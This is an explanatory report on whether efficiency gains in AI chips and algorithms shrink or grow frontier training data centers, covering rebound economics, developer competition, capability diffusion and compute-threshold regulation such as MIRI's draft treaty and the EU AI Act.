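# Rebound effects and whether hardware efficiency gains shrink frontier AI's physical footprint

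## What efficiency, rebound and physical footprint mean

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train their largest models in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips. The biggest of these sites now draw as much power as a mid-sized city. Each year, new chips do more arithmetic per watt of electricity and per dollar of purchase price, but observers disagree about how this affects the size of the largest sites. If next year's chip needs half the energy per operation, the largest training site could shrink by half while doing the same work, or stay the same size while doing twice as much. It could also grow, if cheaper computation makes a much larger model worth paying for.

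Physical footprint here means the power, chips, buildings and land that a training effort uses, measured mainly in megawatts (MW) of power. Its size matters for the electricity grid and also for oversight, because a site of a few megawatts would be much easier to hide than a large one. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, a large site's cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

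### A training run and its power

Training a model means passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch to improve its output. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the run's training compute. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier runs, the largest of their time, at around 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If every person on Earth did one operation per second, this would take about 400 million years.

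No single chip can train a frontier AI model in a useful time. Epoch AI calculates that a 2024 tablet would need about 400,000 years to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Developers therefore divide the work among tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which exchange results throughout the training run. Shorter distances make this exchange faster, so builders pack the chips tightly. One standard Nvidia cabinet holds 72 GPUs on about half a square meter of floor. It draws over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center, and all of that power turns into heat.

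GPUs account for less than half of a site's power load. Epoch AI estimates that in a site with Nvidia's GB200 hardware at peak operation, complete servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their GPUs. Adding network switches and other computing equipment raises the total by a factor of 1.14, and adding cooling, lighting and electrical losses raises it by another factor of 1.4, so the whole site draws 2.44 times as much as its GPUs. In a 100 MW facility, the GPUs draw about 41 MW and all the computing hardware together draws about 71 MW, which is the site's IT power. The other 29 MW goes mostly to cooling.

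Published figures for "power" mix these measures, as well as capacity and consumption. The 96 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power but 19.6 GW of total facility power. Their average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity.

### The power identity

One equation links these quantities:

**average power = training compute ÷ (compute per watt achieved × run duration)**

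Compute per watt is the number of operations per second that the hardware actually delivers for each watt it draws. Chips in a real cluster fall well short of the speeds on their data sheets. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the American Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), reports that most large runs get 30–40% of the chips' theoretical speed. Real systems also use more power per chip than the chip's rating. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at 700 W, but a common eight-chip server needs 1,275 W per chip, and a large cluster about 1,500 W.

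An example run requires 10<sup>26</sup> operations and lasts 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or 116 days. Its chips are rated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, close to the speed of an H100, and at 40% utilization each delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. If each chip draws an average of 1,000 W, including its share of all the overhead, one watt yields 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, or 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> over the run. Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> gives an average power of 25 MW, which supplies 25,000 chips. If the site needs 1,500 W of capacity per chip, its total capacity must be 37.5 MW.

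With four times the training compute, the same arithmetic gives 100,000 chips and 150 MW of capacity. This is close to EPRI's figures for xAI's Grok 3, which are about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at least 100,000 H100 chips and a peak capacity of around 150 MW. The match is only a rough check, since the 116 days and the 40% are assumptions.

Now double the compute per watt. The outcome depends on what the developer does next:

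| Developer's choice | Training compute | Duration | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same schedule | 10<sup>26</sup> | 116 days | 12.5 MW |
| Same model, sooner | 10<sup>26</sup> | 58 days | 25 MW |
| Twice the compute | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 116 days | 25 MW |
| Four times the compute | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 116 days | 50 MW |

All four rows satisfy the identity, so it cannot predict which one will happen. EPRI forecasts with a version of it in which growth in power equals growth in compute divided by growth in efficiency and growth in duration, but warns that the factors may not be independent. A breakthrough in chip efficiency could speed up compute growth instead of slowing power growth. So far, compute has grown faster than efficiency. AI hardware efficiency has risen by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

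### Three kinds of efficiency

In this debate, "efficiency" can mean compute per watt, compute per dollar or algorithmic progress, and each affects the identity differently.

Compute per watt enters the equation directly, and it can rise even when each chip draws more power. Nvidia's B200 is rated at 1,000 W against the H100's 700 W, but it is 127% faster, so it does about 60% more work per watt, according to EPRI. Better cooling and utilization also help, but their potential gains are limited. Google's data centers already draw only about 10% more power than their computing equipment, so perfect cooling would cut their power use by no more than 9%, and utilization cannot exceed 100%.

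Sites differ a good deal in computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI counts capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak performance. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the most IT power of any known AI data center, 1,037 MW, and holds 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about one and a half times as much capacity per megawatt as New Carlisle.

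Compute per dollar does not appear in the identity, so if a chip's price halves and nothing else about it changes, a given training run needs as much power as before. But a developer with a fixed budget can now buy twice as many chips, and the site that houses them needs twice the power. A fall in chip prices by itself never makes a training site smaller. Cheaper chips also tend to matter more than savings on electricity, because chips make up more of the cost.

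Algorithmic progress reduces the numerator, the number of operations, because better training methods reach the same performance with fewer operations on any hardware. EPRI gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with around 10% of the training compute and needed only about 3 MW of power.

A single innovation can improve more than one kind of efficiency. Chips can do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as on 16-bit ones, so switching to the shorter format raises both compute per watt and compute per dollar, if training still works well at the lower precision. EPRI adds that developers might use the change to do more computation.

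### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

Economists first met this problem with coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons rejected the common hope that better engines and furnaces would stretch Britain's coal reserves as "wholly a confusion of ideas". He argued that if a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and demand increases. Eventually, the growth in the number of furnaces more than offsets the coal saved by each. Jevons reported that in Scotland, coal use per ton of iron had fallen by more than two-thirds while total consumption had risen tenfold, which implies that iron output had grown more than thirtyfold.

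The modern term for the general effect is rebound. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, define it as the percentage of the forecast energy saving that the responses of consumers and markets take back:

**rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)**

Suppose that efficiency doubles. If use stayed the same, energy consumption would fall by 50%. But the service is now cheaper, and use rises to 1.5 times its old level. Energy consumption is then 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 of what it was. The saving is 25% instead of 50%, so the rebound is 50%. If use doubles, the saving disappears and the rebound is 100%. If use triples, consumption rises by half and the rebound is 200%. Any rebound above 100% is a case of the Jevons paradox, which energy economists also call "backfire".

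Gillingham and colleagues count growth in energy use as rebound only if the efficiency gain caused it. Putting the Scottish figures straight into the formula gives a rebound of around 1,450%, but railways, population and trade would have raised the demand for iron to some extent even with the old furnaces. Similarly, a strong rebound would make AI's power use rise as chips improve, but so would enthusiasm for AI that had nothing to do with chip efficiency.

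Whether rebound passes 100% depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises for each 1% fall in price. In *The Rebound Effect*, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006) derive that, for a service whose price depends on its energy cost, each 1% gain in efficiency changes energy use by (elasticity − 1)%. In their driving example, with an elasticity of 0.1, cars that are 10% more efficient use about 9% less gasoline. For larger gains with a constant elasticity, energy use is proportional to efficiency raised to the power (elasticity − 1). When efficiency doubles, energy use falls by 29% if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 41% if it is 1.5.

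The elasticity threshold of one holds only if the resource is the whole cost of the service. If electricity is a fifth of the cost of computation, halving the electricity used per operation lowers the total cost per operation by only 10%. Demand for computation would have to double in response to that discount for power use to return to its old level. For small efficiency gains, the threshold is one divided by the resource's share of the cost, which is five in this example. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell point out that efficient equipment often costs more to buy, which weakens the rebound further.

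Measured rebounds are mostly modest. CCCEP (2015), a British research center on climate economics, summarized household studies with best guesses of 10–30% for car travel and for home heating. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire in the literature as a whole, though they called the effect on later innovation a "wild card". The household figures are consistent with Jevons's argument in *The Coal Question*, which exempts home heating and grants that most of the coal people saved at home would be left in the ground for later generations. Unlike a family, which stops heating once the room is warm, a manufacturer keeps adding furnaces as long as they are profitable.

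The evidence for computing is thin. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, Hull and Sattath (2026) collected estimates of the elasticity of demand for cloud computing (rented computing capacity). A study of Amazon's early service found 1.2 for 2013, while more recent work gives averages between about 0.5 and 0.9. They found no estimate for matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates AI training, and the behavior of cloud customers is weak evidence of how a handful of companies competing to build the best model would behave.

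Between 2010 and 2018, computation in the world's data centers grew by 550% while their electricity use grew by only about 6%, as Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) recount in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. They credit steady efficiency gains and the eventual leveling off of demand for each new service, such as video streaming. They don't expect demand to level off for AI models that keep improving with more computation. This is a claim about the elasticity of demand for such models, which no one has yet measured.

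### The frontier facility and the facility for a fixed capability

Jevons's paradox is about total consumption. In the blast-furnace example, each furnace burns less coal, but consumption rises because there are more furnaces. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell make the point more generally, saying that extra demand can mean more devices, larger devices or heavier use of existing ones. A rebound above 100% in AI's total electricity use could therefore come from many mid-sized sites, so it would not by itself prove that the largest training site must grow.

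People who argue about "the size of an AI training facility" often have different facilities in mind. The frontier facility is the site that hosts the largest training run of its day, and its size depends on how much developers choose to spend and how much power they can get. The fixed-capability facility is the site someone would need to train a model to a given level of performance. Better chips and algorithms shrink this second facility, regardless of how much the leading developers spend on the frontier.

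According to Ostrovsky, the power for a frontier run has roughly doubled every year, while the money and energy needed to train a model of a given capability have fallen rapidly. For example, suppose a frontier run draws 100 MW today. If frontier power doubles each year and the power for a fixed capability halves, then in three years a frontier run will draw 800 MW, 64 times the 12.5 MW needed to reproduce today's model. Two models released within a few months of each other already differed by a factor of 50, with DeepSeek-V3 at 3 MW and Grok 3 at 150 MW, though they were not equally capable.

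The shrinking facility deserves more attention if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of skill, and the frontier facility does if the danger or advantage comes from being ahead of everyone else.

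## The case that cheaper computation keeps frontier training in large data centers

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 was as effective as OpenAI's o1, and it had reportedly cost a fraction as much to develop (Fortune, 2025). Many investors concluded that good AI would soon need fewer chips and less electricity. Nvidia's stock fell by about 17%, and energy stocks lost more than $40 billion in a day, according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate*.

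Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied online on January 27, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". The economist Nouriel Roubini expected the news to "massively increase demand for AI compute", and analysts at Morgan Stanley and Bank of America also expected a rebound. Nadella had a stake in this view, since Microsoft was about to report its earnings and Fortune expected questions about its AI spending. He was also predicting growth in total AI use, which many mid-sized data centers could serve.

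In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, applies the idea to training. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A new method that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Amodei says that in practice the gains end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models", limited only by the company's money. He says new generations of hardware "have the same effect".

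Amodei makes this claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In one passage, he says developers spend what they had already planned and get better models. That is a rebound of exactly 100%, enough to keep a training site from shrinking. Elsewhere he says efficiency causes companies to spend "more, not less", which would make the site grow.

By Amodei's numbers, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so doubling efficiency adds about 6 points at every budget. The $10 million model now solves 46% of the tasks instead of 40%, and the $100 million model solves 66% instead of 60%. Moving from the smaller model to the larger one still costs $90 million and still gains 20 points, so the scaling curve alone gives no reason to raise the budget. The stronger form of the argument therefore depends on the value of the extra points. The larger run becomes a better buy only if going from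 46% to 66% is worth more than going from 40% to 60%. Amodei thinks the value at the top of the curve is enormous, but he doesn't estimate it.

### Barnett's economic argument

Matthew Barnett reached a similar conclusion in an early 2025 essay for Epoch AI, although he considers the Jevons analogy misleading. He starts from improvements in algorithms, which the best estimates suggest have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance in pre-training, the first and main stage of training, about threefold a year. DeepSeek's low training cost was another example.

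The next step is the performance effect. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and model quality, show that larger runs give better models. A better algorithm raises the performance a developer can expect from a run of any size, which makes very large runs more lucrative. This holds only if the algorithm still helps at the largest scale, as Barnett expects DeepSeek's main architectural changes to do. He contrasts them with distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which makes existing capability cheaper to copy but does little to advance the frontier.

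Barnett then turns to the customers. When AI gets cheaper, businesses buy more of it in place of other things, above all human labor. Whether they also spend more on it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which the quantity of AI bought, relative to other goods, rises when its relative price falls by 1%. If σ is constant, then:

**spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of AI)<sup>1 − σ</sup>**

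If the price of AI halves, the spending ratio doubles when σ = 2, stays the same when σ = 1, and falls by 29% when σ = 0.5. Economists call AI a "gross substitute" for other goods when σ = 2 and a "gross complement" when σ = 0.5.

Which case applies depends on what AI can do. Barnett compares ordinary computing products to cell phones. A second phone is of little use to someone who already has one, so spending levels off once everyone has a phone. If AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot, he would expect spending on it to level off too, and better algorithms would then reduce spending on compute. An AI that can do a clerk's job is different because employers compare its price with wages, and each fall in that price makes more jobs worth handing over.

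The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Computers' share of GDP rose from a negligible level in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined. Barnett infers from this that computing was a gross substitute in its early decades and became a gross complement as its markets filled up.

He compares spending on compute with wages to show how far it could rise. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, while all computing hardware accounts for about 0.6%. If AI could do every job, employers would have a reason to raise their spending on compute 100-fold, to roughly today's wage bill, and economic growth would add to that increase.

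The 100-fold figure is best treated as an upper bound for a given level of output, since no employer would pay more for an AI than for the worker it replaces. If AI did all the same work for a quarter of the wages, compute spending would reach 15% of GDP, a 25-fold increase. Some of that spending would go to running models, so the bound can't be used to estimate the size of a training run, but it suggests how much revenue a developer might hope to win with a better model.

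### Competition between developers

A developer without rivals could keep the savings from greater efficiency. But suppose two rivals each plan a $1 billion training run, and a new method doubles efficiency for both. One trains its planned model for $500 million and keeps the rest. The other spends the full $1 billion on a model that would have cost $2 billion under the old method. If customers choose the better model, the first developer loses its market despite saving $500 million.

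Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, turn this into a formal model. They call the result the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. In their model, if the leading developer stops investing, the economic value of its AI model decays at the rate

**δ<sub>0</sub> + δ<sub>1</sub>g, with δ<sub>1</sub> = 1 + θ(1 − 1/N)**

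Here δ<sub>0</sub> is ordinary wear and upkeep, g is the growth rate of the best available algorithms and hardware, N is the number of developers, and θ measures how strongly customers respond to differences in capability. With five developers and θ = 1, δ<sub>1</sub> is 1.8, so if technology advances by 10% a year, an idle leader loses 18% of its model's value each year on top of the ordinary wear. Faster efficiency gains increase that loss. This result assumes that a model's value depends on how it compares with its rivals.

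Data on actual use partly support that assumption. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. None of the ten most popular models there in December 2025 had existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. But about 90% of use went to models that scored 0.6 or less on a capability index, while the top model scored above 0.7.

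Competition can also push developers to turn savings into lower prices. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model's cheapest version, by 80%, and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), customers had become much more interested in price, and cheap Chinese models were adding to the pressure. A developer that cuts prices has less money for its next training run, unless the lower prices bring in enough new business to make up the difference.

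OpenAI left the price of its most powerful version, Sol, unchanged, which fits a wider pattern. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of model prices from 2020 to 2026, found that the prices of economy models halved every 1.1 years, while those of flagship models showed almost no steady decline. Amodei had predicted a similar split in an interview with ChinaTalk after the DeepSeek releases. He expected that several companies would soon produce models of that quality very cheaply, while several, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones.

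### Extending the argument to any hardware

A developer who can buy twice as much useful computation per dollar faces the same choice whether the gain comes from an algorithm, a new Nvidia chip or a machine that computes with light. Wiesner and colleagues expect that even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times, developers would probably reinvest the gains in deeper reasoning and larger deployments. They argue that earlier language models ran short of good human-written text to learn from, whereas reasoning models can generate and grade their own training material. On this view, a radically better kind of chip would let the leading developers do far larger training runs in data centers as big as today's or bigger.

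The extension needs all of the following premises:

1. More computation keeps improving models at the new scale. Hardware that made computation 100 times cheaper would take developers far beyond any run they have tried.
2. The improvement is valuable enough to absorb the whole gain. If developers spend only half of it on larger runs, the site still shrinks.
3. The new hardware suits the largest runs, with enough memory and fast enough links between chips. If it worked only for small models, it would mostly help developers with small budgets.
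4. The leading developers can buy it in large quantities, and can find the money and the power to use it.
5. Spending on the new hardware brings power use with it. If a chip needed a hundredth of the energy per operation but cost as much per operation as before, a developer with an unchanged budget would need a hundredth of the power.
6. Developers still concentrate a training run in one place.

Barnett and Amodei wrote mainly about algorithms, for which power use rises and falls with spending. An algorithm that needs half as many operations needs half the chips and half the electricity, so a developer who spends the savings on more of the same chips uses as much power as before. New hardware can change how much power each dollar of spending uses, but neither of them discusses that case.

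### The objection from energy economics

Energy economists mostly find rebounds below 100%. The household estimates of 10–30% include only the extra use of the improved product. Estimates for the whole economy are higher. They also include what people do with the money they save and how prices and growth respond.

Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 such studies in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*. Twenty-one used general equilibrium models, which simulate how all the markets in an economy adjust to a change, and the other 12 used various methods. Most of the 33 studies estimated a rebound of 50% or more. The studies were too few and too different from one another to pool statistically, so the reviewers summarized them in prose.

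Gillingham and colleagues are more skeptical of large rebounds. They stress that many estimates of how demand responds to energy prices fail to isolate cause and effect. In *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect*, they give around 60% as a plausible upper bound on the total rebound.

If AI training had a 60% rebound, its footprint would shrink, but slowly. Doubling compute per watt would cut a 100 MW site to 80 MW instead of 50 MW. Five doublings would cut it to about 33 MW if nothing else changed.

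The comparison with AI chips isn't exact. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish between a costless gain in energy efficiency and a gain that comes with other changes to the product. A new AI chip is usually the second kind, since it tends to be faster and cheaper per operation as well as more efficient. Developers may respond much more strongly to these improvements together than to the energy saving alone.

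Barnett accepts the energy studies' findings and cites them as one of his reasons for calling the Jevons analogy misleading. But he argues that no economic law fixes the size of a rebound, which varies by market. More efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money. He therefore looks at AI directly and finds that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly.

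This record shows that spending on compute can rise while algorithms improve, but it doesn't prove that better algorithms raised spending. Suppose enthusiasm for AI would have raised spending 3,000-fold with the old algorithms, because developers would have paid more for the same results. Better algorithms would then have saved money, even though spending rose a thousandfold. Barnett's figures also combine spending on chips for training and for running models, across many sites.

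### Simulated and measured demand for AI

Some researchers have tried to fill the gap with simulations. In Zhang and Zhang's model, cheaper AI leads software companies to redesign their products to use longer chains of reasoning and more steps per task, so demand for computation rises by a larger percentage than the price falls. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) adds AI to an established model of energy and the economy and finds that price has little effect. Electricity demand stays within 5% of the baseline at price elasticities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, but changing the assumed response to rising incomes moves demand by anything from −56% to +146%. The two models disagree because they rest on different assumptions about demand, so neither is evidence of how developers or customers actually behave.

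Demirer and colleagues estimated demand from real transactions by comparing companies that sell access to the same open model at different prices. A company that charged 1% less sold about 1.1% more tokens, the units of text used to measure usage. Much of that response can come from customers switching between sellers, so demand in the market as a whole must be less sensitive to price. The researchers take this as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They leave the long run open, because businesses need time to work out what to do with cheaper AI. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic, though it finds that some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total token consumption rose.

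A price cut can pay off for one developer even if the market as a whole barely grows. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use of GPT-5.6 models before and during a 19-day discount program in the summer of 2026. Luna's price was down by 90% for most of that time, and its use rose 13.8-fold. Terra's was down by 60%, and its use rose 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, which had no discount yet, rose by only about 11%. These figures suggest that customers spent more on both discounted models than before, as in Jevons's account of coal. But the models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, and about three-quarters of the market share they gained came from other companies.

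These data all describe customers using finished models, not developers deciding how large a model to train. The closest parallel to Amodei's claim is how customers responded to falling prices. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant through 2025, because they kept moving to better models.

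## The case that efficiency will let capable models be trained in small facilities

A customer satisfied with GPT-4's abilities could have kept all of that thousandfold saving. Training a model to a given level of ability has also become cheaper, and that is what matters to a government worried about one dangerous skill.

If any model above some level of ability can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a rule against such models has to cover the smallest facility that can train one. This fixed-capability facility shrinks as chips and algorithms improve, whatever the leading developers build.

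The argument therefore holds for a rebound of any size. A strong rebound might even speed up the shrinkage, because the leaders pay for research and new chips that others can later copy or buy.

### How a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put this argument and the rebound argument into one model:

**performance = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(investment))**

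The function f<sub>h</sub> (hardware price-performance) turns dollars into operations, and f<sub>a</sub> (algorithmic efficiency) turns operations into performance, a direct measure such as a model's error rate on test data. Both efficiencies improve over time. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and may appear abruptly as performance rises smoothly.

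The model can be drawn as a rising curve of performance against investment. An efficiency gain shifts the curve up and to the left. The same performance then costs less, which is the access effect, and the same money buys a better model, which is the performance effect that Amodei and Barnett rely on. One shift produces both effects as long as the curve is still rising.

Pilz and colleagues give examples of the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

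They then follow three kinds of actor toward the same "Capability X": a large investor that tries to advance the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual. With invented budgets of $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, and a hundredfold efficiency gain at each stage, the example runs like this:

| Stage | Cost of Capability X | Who can train a model that has it |
|---|---|---|
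| 0 | $10 billion | No one |
| 1 | $100 million | The large investor |
| 2 | $1 million | The large investor and the secondary actor |
| 3 | $10,000 | All three |

By stage 3, the large investor can afford 10,000 times the computation that Capability X requires and has presumably moved on to capabilities no one else can reach. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors are usually the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, and that everyone else gains access later.

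They allow for two exceptions. Once extra performance stops being useful, the leaders gain nothing more from efficiency and the others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A dangerous capability could also appear first in a small specialized model. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

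The three-actor example also assumes constant budgets, equal access to efficiency gains, and actors who use only models they have trained themselves. Leading developers have raised their budgets steeply, which widens their advantage but doesn't keep Capability X expensive. They also keep their best methods secret and sometimes design their own chips, which slows the spread of efficiency gains to others. For example, OpenAI described GPT-2's design in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

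Dropping the last assumption weakens the case for worrying about small facilities. People can rent access to a leader's model, steal it, or download it if the developer has released its parameters (the numbers set during training). Someone who can download a model with Capability X doesn't need a training facility of any size.

### What follows for policy

Pilz and colleagues want governments to focus first on the developers that invest the most, because they usually reach new capabilities before others do. Governments could require these developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results, and could monitor the largest clusters of chips. The researchers expect such oversight to help with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

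The interval between stages 1 and 2 is the time available to prepare. Leading developers could use their models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could have DNA suppliers screen customers' orders. Pilz and colleagues also advise against releasing the parameters of advanced models, since a release would end the interval immediately.

Some capabilities, possibly including some in biology, may favor attackers so heavily that no defense works. They suggest that governments may have to limit the spread of such capabilities, for instance with moratoria on particular areas of research, though they doubt that anyone could control the spread fully.

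The model's curves are conceptual, so they show the order of events but not their timing. The interval between events could be six months or ten years. The model also measures investment in dollars, so it doesn't distinguish cheaper chips, which leave a site's power needs unchanged, from chips that do more computation per watt.

### A threshold of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has done more than most to plan for training in small facilities. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup>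 and 10<sup>24</sup>.

To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility open to inspectors. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, if the chips share a site, are linked by fast connections or work together over a network. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinets exceeds this threshold about tenfold. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second threshold of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

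Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the number 16:

- It fits the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. An undeclared cluster could do small runs, but a prohibited one would be impractically slow.
- They think training on this scale probably poses little risk, provided that governments also restrict research into better algorithms.
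- Few private individuals would break the rule by accident, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.
- A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, though they say the limit might have to fall to 8.

Even 16 may be too low to enforce. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor clusters of that size reliably.

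The limit counts computing capacity, not chips or watts, so algorithms and hardware undermine it in different ways. A better algorithm lets 16 H100-equivalents train a more capable model. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year and conclude that the cluster size that triggers monitoring would have to fall at the same rate. It would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one during the third year.

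As chips become more efficient, a smaller machine can supply the computing power of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s in two standard servers draw about 20 kW. If chips became a hundred times as efficient, the same capacity would need 200 W, which an ordinary desktop computer can draw. Regulators enforcing a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would then have to track household machines or raise the limit and accept more unsupervised training. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

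The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Article VIII covers research into training methods that would greatly reduce the computation needed for superintelligence, and into the design of more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues explain that a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, which makes it easier to conceal.

MIRI set the limits low because, it says, nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. The choice of 16 is therefore not evidence that 16 chips can train one today. At the speed MIRI assumes, they would take 200 years to complete a frontier run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But even these limits are loose for specialized models, since 16 H100s could perform AlphaFold's 10<sup>20</sup> operations in under two hours.

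### How many models will pass a fixed threshold

The EU AI Act already uses a fixed threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above this threshold by about mid-2025.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the numbers for higher thresholds. It estimates the largest training run of each year from spending, hardware price-performance and the length of runs. It then distributes the year's other models below that run, roughly as developers distributed them between 2010 and 2024. In the median scenario, the total above 10<sup>26</sup> operations grows from 10 models at the start of 2026 to about 30 a year later and 80 by 2028. By 2030 more than 100 models exceed 10<sup>27</sup>. The scenarios differ widely by then:

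| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> by 2030 | First model above 10<sup>28</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 | 2027 |

These totals include only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many citations or users, so they leave out many models far below the frontier. When Epoch AI made the projection, at least 324 models had probably passed 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and only 156 of them were notable.

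A regulator who wants to examine every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations will therefore need a much larger staff or a higher threshold. The projection is weaker evidence that small facilities will train these models. In the median scenario, spending on the largest cluster triples each year, while hardware price-performance improves only 1.3-fold. Most of the growth in the largest runs comes from bigger budgets, so many of the models above the threshold could be trained in large data centers. The projection also uses a fixed amount of computation rather than a fixed level of capability, and it leaves out algorithmic progress.

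### Why a sudden change in hardware could matter more

If the facility needed to train a model of a given capability shrinks at a steady rate, regulators can lower their thresholds on a schedule and predict when the system will stop working. A sudden drop would remove that warning. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example. By one estimate, it cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

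A new kind of hardware could bring a larger jump. Compute per watt has recently improved by about 40% a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take almost 14 years. If a new chip delivered that gain at once, a training site that draws 37.5 MW could draw 375 kW instead, provided that cooling and other overhead fell in proportion.

In the three-actor example, if the cost of Capability X falls straight from $10 billion to $1 million, the large investor and the secondary actor can reach it at the same time. That leaves no time to test the first models or prepare defenses.

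Rules can take years to catch up with gains in hardware efficiency. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary, and lists "increased hardware efficiency" as one possible reason. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

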